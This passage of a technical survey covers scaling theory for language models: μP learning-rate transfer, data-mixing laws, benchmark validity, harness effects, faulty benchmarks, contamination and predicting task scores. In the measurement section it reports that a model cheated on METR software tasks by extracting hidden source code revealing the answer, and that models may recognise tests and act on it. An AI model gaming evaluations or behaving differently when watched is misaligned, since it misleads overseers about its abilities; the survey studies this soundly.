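The clearest practical success of architecture theory comes from studying infinitely wide networks. Each unit in a wide network adds up many small contributions, so random differences average out and theorists can calculate what happens in the limit. The result depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. Some choices lead to the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the network's features stay almost fixed and training only changes how the network combines them. The random-feature models used to explain scaling laws are an extreme case. Other choices lead to the rich, or feature-learning, regime, where training still changes the features, however wide the network is.

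The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for staying in the feature-learning regime. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes μP's aim as keeping training stable while every part of the network learns adequately, even as the width goes to infinity. Each unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights have random signs, so their contributions partly cancel, and the sum stays about the same size as n grows if each weight is about 1/√n. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes don't cancel. If the optimizer Adam moves each weight by about η, the sum moves by about nη, so η has to shrink as 1/n for the sum to change by the same amount at every width.

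Suppose a developer finds that 0.008 is the best learning rate for a model of width 256 and wants to train one of width 2,048, which is eight times as wide. For Adam, the rules give:

| Parameters | Rate at width 256 | Rate at width 2,048 | Typical starting weight in the wider model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.008 | 0.008 | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | 0.008 | 0.001 | Divided by √8, or 2.8 |
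| Output layer | 0.008 | 0.001 | Divided by 8 |

The developer still tunes one number, the base learning rate of 0.008, and the rules convert it for each layer. Under the standard parameterization, all layers share one learning rate, and its best value falls as the model gets wider. Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that, for networks without nonlinear functions, the best base rate under μP instead approaches a constant above zero as width grows.

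*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tests these same two widths in a hybrid model. The best base learning rate was 1.0, in that study's units, at both width 256 and width 2,048, where the model had 1.24 billion parameters. At the larger width, raising the rate to 1.5 increased the loss by 0.289 nats, averaged over seeds. But after 2,000 training steps instead of 20,000, 1.5 was the better rate. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mixture-of-experts models with 5.6 billion and 20.7 billion parameters. The two sizes had matching best rates at each amount of data, but those rates fell slightly as the data grew.

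The original rules cover width but not training length, so developers need another rule for longer runs. In the rule used by *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) examines when transfer should work if width and training length grow together. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles quickly compared with the model's performance.

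The learning rate also needs a correction for depth. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24, as width grew in proportion to depth. An extension called Depth-μP kept it between 0.014 and 0.016. Models trained with and without the extension reached similar losses at their best learning rates, so it reduced the need for tuning but didn't produce a better model.

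Researchers also dispute why μP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay keeps the changes in internal representations steady across widths. They also found that a different warmup schedule could largely replace μP's scaling. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that changing only the embedding layer's learning rate makes the standard parameterization transfer almost as well as μP. Developers can rely on μP within the range where others have tested it, but its success is weaker evidence for the infinite-width theory than it first appears.

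## Working out what the mix of training data changes

Scaling laws measure training data by the number of tokens. That number is useful only for comparing models trained on the same kind of text. As Liu, Bertsch and colleagues remark in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), even a trillion tokens would be worthless if every one were the word "the".

Realistic differences in content also matter a lot. For *RegMix* (2024), Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens each, using different mixtures of 17 sources such as web pages, computer code and Wikipedia. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the worst model scored 18.9% and the best 33.5%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, scores ranged from 33.0% to 43.4%. On Social IQA, a test of social common sense, the best and worst scores differed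 by only 1.5 points. A law based only on model size and number of training tokens would predict the same score for all 64 models on each test.

Researchers can find out how the content of training data affects language models through an observational study of existing models, which can include very large ones, or through a controlled study in which they train new models on different data.

### Comparing 92 open models

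Liu, Bertsch and colleagues made the broadest comparison of existing models, covering 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were transformers that use every parameter on every token, and none had gone through post-training. For each model, they recorded details of the architecture, the number of training tokens, and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in the training data.

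Many developers had not fully documented their training data, so the researchers also examined text generated by the models. They gave each model only the start-of-text marker, had it generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages, and used another language model to sort the passages by type. For models with documented training data, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share of web text. Stylistic measures such as sentence length were less reliable.

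They then trained predictors made of decision trees to estimate each model's score on 12 benchmarks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether more than 20% of the data is code, and gives a number at the end of each branch. One version used only size and tokens. The other could add any feature that reduced the error. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting. The first column of errors comes from guessing the median score every time.

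| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | All features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| MMLU (exam questions, with five examples) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |

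The added features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% to 28%. On most benchmarks, though, model size and the number of training tokens had already removed much more of the error. The predictions were generally accurate, except on Lambada, where even the full predictor was wrong by almost seven points on average.

Code had the clearest effect of any type of data. Models with more than 20 to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on tests of ordinary language, and a share of 15 to 25% seemed the best compromise. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to size mattered little. After a correction for the tendency of noisy results to look large, three popular choices were associated with gains of only 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The 92 models were all conventional transformers, so this result is compatible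 with the large differences Allen-Zhu found between transformers and fixed-state models.

To check the findings about data, the researchers trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures. About 8% code was best for natural-language reasoning alone, and 15 to 25% was best for language and code together, as the comparison had suggested. Models trained on more web text also generally did worse on TruthfulQA, except that on a loss-based measure, a model with 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30%. These runs covered only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned training schedule, so the evidence is preliminary.

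The comparison cannot show that code caused anything, because particular data mixtures and architectures were popular in the same years, and developers are less likely to release models that turned out badly. The predictors also can't extrapolate, because a decision tree gives the same answer for every model beyond its last dividing line. It would treat a model with ten trillion parameters like the largest ones in the collection, and few of those had more than 50 billion. Researchers still have to test the mixtures that the comparison suggests.

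### Formulas for mixtures

Researchers who train their own models can fit a formula to the results, just as they do for size. In *Data Mixing Laws* (2024), Ye, Liu and colleagues began with two sources, code from GitHub and web pages. They trained small models with code shares from 25% to 75% and measured the loss on each kind of text. Once they subtracted a constant floor, the logarithm of the loss on each source fell in a straight line as that source's share rose. For several sources, they extended this to

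L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + …).

Here L_i is the loss on text of type i, r_j is the share of source j in the training data, and c_i is the floor. The constant t_ij measures how much source j helps or hurts on text of type i. If t is −2 for the effect of training on code on the loss on code, and zero for everything else, each extra ten percentage points of code multiply the code loss above the floor by 0.82. Ye and colleagues preferred this to a power law because a power law predicts infinite loss when a source's share is zero, while a model trained without code can still predict code to some extent from what it learned from other sources.

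They combined the formula with scaling laws for size and training steps, then used small training runs to choose a mixture for a model with one billion parameters. That model performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture, so the chosen mixture saved about a third of the training steps.

This formula holds size and tokens fixed, so one has to refit it at each scale. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) put everything into one equation in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*:

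L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The new second term depends only on the shares h₁, h₂ and so on, and the rest is the Chinchilla formula. Because the terms are added together, the best mixture is the same for every model size. In a "joint" version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

The researchers fitted both versions to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained on seven sources, then tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on new mixtures. The additive version's average error was 0.31% for C4 web pages but 4.45% for Wikipedia. At a loss of 2 nats, the Wikipedia error would be 0.09 nats, almost twice the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. The joint version reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but was less accurate than the additive version on five of the seven sources.

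The resulting mixtures were still useful. Shukor and colleagues trained four models of 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. The model trained on the dataset's standard mixture scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Equal shares gave 30%, and the mixture predicted to minimise average loss on the training sources gave 32%. The best result, 37%, came from the mixture predicted to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset used to train assistants. On HellaSwag, all four models scored between 70% and 72%. So the mixture can determine whether a model beats guessing on one test while hardly affecting its score on another.

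The small runs needed for the forecasts used about four times as much compute as one of these 7-billion-parameter runs, although later experiments suggested that 10 to 20 different mixtures are enough for a good fit. The formula also assumes that the mixture never changes during training and that no text repeats, but developers often have to repeat scarce, high-quality text.

### Why sources affect one another

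These formulas are fitted curves and don't explain why adding code would change the loss on novels. Dai and Zheng (2026) propose an explanation in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They extend the discrete-skills theory of Michaud and colleagues by assuming that all sources share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each source also has many rarer skills of its own. A model has room for a limited number of skills, so learning more from one source leaves less room for skills from the others.

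Suppose source i makes up a share h_i of the data, and the model has learned its x_i most common skills. The remaining loss on that source is c_i x_i^(−b_i), where c_i and b_i are constants. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, so the model should fill its capacity in such a way that one more skill from any source would be worth the same. That requires

h_i b_i c_i x_i^(−b_i−1)

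to be equal for all sources. If two sources have the same constants, x is proportional to h^(1/(b+1)). With b = 0.34 and an 80:20 mixture, the larger source gets about 2.8 times as many skills as the smaller one, and the loss above the floor is about 42% higher on the smaller source. Adding code therefore raises the loss on novels because it pushes the rarest novel-reading skills out of the model.

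Taken alone, this account implausibly implies that the best training mixture for a developer who cares equally about four sources always contains 25% of each. The additive formula of Shukor and colleagues instead put the best mixture for four sources at roughly 34%, 17%, 32% and 17%. Dai and Zheng explain the difference by noting that a model also learns each skill imperfectly if it has seen few examples. This adds a loss of A_i(Dh_i)^(−a_i), where A_i and a_i are further constants. The loss shrinks more slowly for some sources than for others, so the best mixture includes extra data from these harder sources.

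They tested the theory on the 64 *RegMix* models, using some to fit the constants and the rest to check the predictions. The average error was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the best earlier formula, the additive one. The theory also used far fewer constants, 85 for the 17 sources, while the additive formula used 595. Even without the second effect, the theory's average error was 2.06%, with 51 constants.

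This is evidence that capacity and noise are the right things to model, but the theory doesn't pass the derivation test, because Dai and Zheng fitted its constants to the losses of trained models instead of counting skills in the text. The noise term is also infinite for a source that the mixture leaves out, so they had to drop those cases from the fit.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of choosing mixtures in *Aioli* and traced their inconsistent results to inaccurate constants in otherwise good formulas. The text used to measure loss can also change which training dataset looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined earlier models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss on C4 text, the models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, but at a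 given loss on a collection of 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 did better.

### Letting small models choose the data

Developers who only want to know which of two datasets is better may not need a formula. They can train a small model on each and assume that the dataset that gives the better small model will also give the better large one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this assumption rank invariance and points out that the additive formula implies it too.

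*RegMix* relies on it as well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained 512 models of one million parameters, using about 2% of the compute needed for one of their billion-parameter models, and fitted a predictor to the losses on web text. Its ranking of the 64 large models correlated at 0.97 with the true ranking. They also found that good benchmark results were more closely associated with low loss on general web text than with low loss on Wikipedia, which developers had often favoured for its apparent quality.

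Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built *DataDecide* to test the assumption on a wider range of data. They used 25 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. They averaged the results on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

The researchers compared 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs. They used the results of 150-million-parameter models to predict which dataset in each pair would be better for one-billion-parameter models. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the larger models' compute. Accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. Small models were useful for predicting results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but almost no use for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no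 questions, where the researchers needed results from the billion-parameter runs themselves.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each dataset and comparing the extrapolated scores. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute. This is surprising, because only a scaling law can, in principle, predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Overtaking was apparently too rare, or the fitted curves too noisy, for that advantage to show. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation in a dataset's accuracy due to chance could be as high as 2 points, so some close pairs may have had no real winner.

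An 80% success rate is useful to a developer choosing among several data mixes on a limited budget. The rankings are weaker as a theory, because they don't show how large the difference between two mixes will be or why it exists. The target models were also less than seven times the size of the small ones, and it is unclear whether the rankings would hold for models a thousand times larger still.

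### Variety and new combinations

Knowing a dataset's sources gives little indication of how varied its text is. Variety may matter most for systematic generalization, the ability to use familiar parts in combinations that never appeared in training. For example, someone who knows what "Anna sees Ben" means also understands "Ben sees Anna" without having heard it before.

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) tested this in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*. Their models translated commands such as "squat twice and crawl opposite left" into sequences of actions. Each command joined two phrases, each containing one of eight verbs. One verb never appeared in a certain position during training but always appeared there in the test.

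The researchers varied how evenly the verbs occurred in the other position. They measured this by the entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of examples with verb v. If one verb fills every example, H is 0 bits. If all eight are equally common, it is 3 bits. In every case the missing combination was still missing, so a model could succeed only by working out that the verbs are interchangeable.

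A transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network all became more accurate as entropy rose, doing poorly at 1 bit and well at 3. Doubling the number of distinct training examples from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the transformer, and during tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones. A fourth network, designed to treat verbs as interchangeable, succeeded even at 0 bits. The right architecture can therefore substitute for varied data, at least when someone knows in advance which parts are interchangeable.

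Entropy explained only part of the transformer's accuracy, which differed between two training mixes that both had 2 bits of entropy. When all eight verbs appeared but one of them made up about 63% of the examples, the transformer was almost always right. When only four verbs appeared, equally often, its accuracy was about 80%. The transformer seems to have needed to see every verb at least occasionally, and entropy alone doesn't show whether it did.

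This is the kind of controlled study that the intervention test requires, because the researchers changed one property of the data and accuracy changed with it. But the models had fewer than five million parameters, and the commands used only 16 different words. The claim that more data or larger models cannot make up for low entropy is well supported only for models and vocabularies that small.

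### Tracing an ability to particular text

Other researchers start from a single ability and look for the training text that produces it. Factual knowledge is the easiest ability to study this way, because they can measure it in bits. A birth year chosen at random from 128 possibilities, for example, carries 7 bits. If researchers invent a million people with 40 bits of random facts about each, and a model with 20 million parameters learns them all, it has stored 2 bits per parameter. Researchers can then add more people until the model starts failing to learn them all. The most bits per parameter it stores is its knowledge capacity.

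In Allen-Zhu's tests with invented biographies, architectures differed greatly in how well they learned rarely repeated facts, but the gaps mostly disappeared once the models had seen each fact often enough. To predict which facts a model will know, we would therefore need to know how often each fact appears in its training data, not just the total number of tokens.

For other abilities, researchers can estimate the influence of individual documents. Suppose the model takes one small training step on a document. The step moves the parameters against the document's gradient, g_d, by an amount η. If g_q is the gradient of the loss on a question's correct answer, that loss changes by about

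−η g_q · g_d.

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and a training step on the document makes the correct answer more likely. Practical methods also correct for the shape of the loss, then rank a large sample of documents by estimated influence.

Ruis and colleagues (2024), cited by Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, looked for the documents that influence reasoning. They found that the influence was spread over many documents, and that the important ones tended to contain procedures, meaning text that explains how to do something. If that holds generally, a model learns to solve a type of problem mainly from explanations and worked methods, and removing any one document would change little. The finding might also help explain why moderate amounts of code are associated with better reasoning, since a program is a procedure written out in full, but the 92-model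 comparison cannot test this.

Influence estimates describe small changes to one trained model. They don't show what would have happened if the developers had trained it without any procedural text, because the model might have learned the same skill from something else. Only retraining without that text could show this.

### What a theory of data would have to measure

Labels such as "web" and "code" are too crude for a theory because they describe where text came from, not what a model can learn from it. Several *DataDecide* datasets come from the same web pages and differ only in the filter, so a theory based only on the share of web text would predict that they are equally good.

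The experiments suggest better quantities to measure. In Dai and Zheng's theory, how sources compete for capacity depends on how often each skill occurs in each source and how many skills the sources share. Learning facts depends on how often they are repeated. Handling new combinations depends on how evenly the parts occur and whether any are missing, and reasoning probably depends on how much of the text explains a procedure. Predicting the exponent of the loss requires different statistics, such as how fast correlations and uncertainty fall with distance. Other properties of the data affect which circuits form.

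Most of these are hard to measure in real text. Researchers haven't agreed on a list of skills to count. The constants in Dai and Zheng's theory come from trained models, and so does one of the two measurements Cagnetta and colleagues use to derive the exponent. Outsiders often can't measure any of these because developers keep their training data secret.

A convincing test would use two datasets that match in sources, proportions and number of tokens but differ in one measured property. Before anyone trained a model on either dataset, the theorist would predict how the two models would differ in a particular ability. Wold and colleagues could come close to this because they generated their own language and knew how often each verb appeared in each position. They consider such counts generally intractable for real text.

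## Measuring a capability

Researchers usually check a prediction about a model's abilities against its score on a task. A score can understate what the model can do, or overstate it if the model saw the answers during training. If a theory predicts that a model will be good at arithmetic and the model does badly on an arithmetic test, either the theory or the test may be at fault.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

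Psychologists have long faced this problem with intelligence and personality, which they also cannot observe directly. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by separating the phenomenon, the task and the metric. For GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A model that reasons well can still lose marks by misreading a question or making a multiplication error.

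A valid test covers all the important parts of an ability and predicts performance outside the test. Its results should also agree with results from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with results from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

To see how often benchmark makers address these issues, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. After a keyword search and automatic screening, 29 experts reviewed the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

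The makers of 12.3% of the tests took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, forbids calculators, so its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle the same problems with larger numbers.

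The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Tests of supposedly similar abilities often give different results. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Two mathematics benchmarks had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that a data mix chosen to improve one benchmark often lowers scores on others in the same category. A theorist who predicts "better mathematical reasoning" therefore has to specify the test.

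### How the setup changes the score

Evaluators usually test a model through a harness, a program that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history the model can see. The harness can affect the result as much as the model does.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best Standard score.

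OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this finding.

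Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do. If a capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, Astra's higher score is better evidence of its capability, and the lower one mostly shows how well it performs with a poor memory. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

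More elaborate harnesses can also supply part of the ability. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Forecasts and comparisons of scores therefore have to specify the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large improvement.

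### Faulty questions and disputed marks

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers screened the problems, and developers widely used it to measure models' progress in programming.

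OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

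These figures imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress had slowed as the models ran out of fair problems to solve, but an observer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were reaching their limits.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also describes faults that raise scores, such as tests that check too little to catch an incomplete repair. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the best model passed.

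Even with sound questions, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. The choice of metric can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and it can also change the size of a result enormously. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR marks such attempts:

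| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. When a model succeeds by cheating, we can't tell whether it could have done the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Excluding such attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge Sol's overall level.

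METR also saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that results may not carry over to ordinary use if a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge. The problem is smaller when real tasks look just like the test, because the model would suspect that they were tests too.

### Practising for the test

Test questions can enter the training data as exact copies, as paraphrases that a text-matching search would miss, or through other datasets made from the benchmark (*BAITBENCH*, 2026). This is called contamination. One way to detect it is to ask a model for details it should not know. Given only the identification number of one SWE-bench problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced wording from its description and the official repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests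 were faulty, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes.

Removing the test questions from the training data would not make scores comparable, because models can also practise on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models, meaning models that had not gone through post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy, A, with the formula

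A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the pretraining compute, c is the log of compute at which accuracy starts to rise above the guessing rate r, and α is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

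Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave the practice material only to a copy of each older model, the copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had held. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when each model was scored on the answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation, but they scored higher than older models when the same questions listed the answers as options. Memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests in general.

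Developers can build this practice into pretraining without adding any exam questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, describes a method that selects web documents for their similarity to benchmark questions. The amount of such material is part of the data mix, one of the design factors the theory starts from, and a forecast that ignores it could be wrong by as much as 19 points.

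The gap between old and new models does not appear on every benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks this score was stable from one period to the next, while in mathematics it kept rising. They also found no clear evidence that contamination had raised the scores of leading models on AIME 2025. They tested their predictions on models from mid-2024 onwards, so much of the change in training practice may have happened before then.

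Giving every model the same practice also makes benchmarks rank models more consistently. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned each of their 61 models on each benchmark's own training set, the average rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement without a training set. These methods measure what a model could do after practice, which is probably easier for a theory to predict because it depends less on what each developer included in the training data. A safety evaluator who needs to know what a released model does still has to test it without the added practice.

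### Putting models and questions on one scale

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are. Item response theory, which examiners developed for tests of people, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 for every question. Model A scores 50% on a test of difficulty 1, and model B scores 50% on a test of difficulty 3. Their scores are equal, but their abilities are 1 and 3, and the formula fills in the rest of the table:

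| | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 3) | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The middle column gives predicted results on a test that neither model has taken. Other models must have taken it, though, because their answers determine its difficulty. The method cannot predict results on a new question, or for a model that nobody has tested.

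It also assumes that the questions all measure a single ability and have the same order of difficulty for every model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that models can solve very hard university mathematics and still struggle with basic arithmetic. No value of θ fits a model that usually gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. They also object that the estimates depend heavily on which models and tests are included.

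Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each question demands before any model answers it. They wrote 18 scales, most of which measure a kind of reasoning or knowledge. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has a top category of 5 or more. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two of the scales cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill, such as asking for ten easy sums at once.

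The researchers tested 15 models on these questions and worked out each model's ability on the same scales. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its second ability is too low. Since rating a question requires only its text, the method can predict performance on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor trained on the ratings did better than predictors that worked directly from the text, especially on new benchmarks. They also found that knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while training to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning. A theory needs links like these between abilities and design factors. The method assumes that the scales, which draw partly on human psychology, suit language models, and that the model used to rate the questions does so accurately.

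Combined indices instead reduce a model's results to one number. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, applies a formula like the one above to whole benchmarks, giving each benchmark a difficulty and each model a single capability. It can compare models that have no tests in common, and estimate a model's score on a benchmark that other models have taken. It cannot estimate a new benchmark's difficulty until some models have been tested on it.

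An index of this kind is useful only if one underlying ability accounts for most of the differences between models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested 61 models and found that, after equal practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, and 93% within one family. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any two skills improve together over such a range, even if no single ability underlies both. Comparing many models of the same size would be a stricter test, because a single score may miss differences between them. For example, Allen-Zhu compared a transformer and Gated DeltaNet at the same size and found that their benchmark averages were nearly equal, but the transformer was far better at recalling facts from its input.

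## Predicting task scores from the loss

Developers forecast a large model's loss mainly to learn how well the model will perform. Researchers usually predict its benchmark score in three steps. A scaling law predicts the loss from the training compute, or from the model's size and amount of training data. A second curve converts this loss into the probability that the model will assign to the right answers, and a third converts that probability into a score.

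Each link adds errors. The first has the usual problems of extrapolating a loss from small models. The second depends on the training data, since models with the same average loss can differ on the few tokens that determine a test score. In the third, a small error in the probability may barely change the score or may shift it by several points, depending on where the model is on the curve.

Many researchers merge the first two links by fitting the scaling law to the task loss, which is the loss on the text of the right answers alone. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this two-stage method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their first stage is the Chinchilla formula with new constants for each benchmark. Their second is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of the form

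score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

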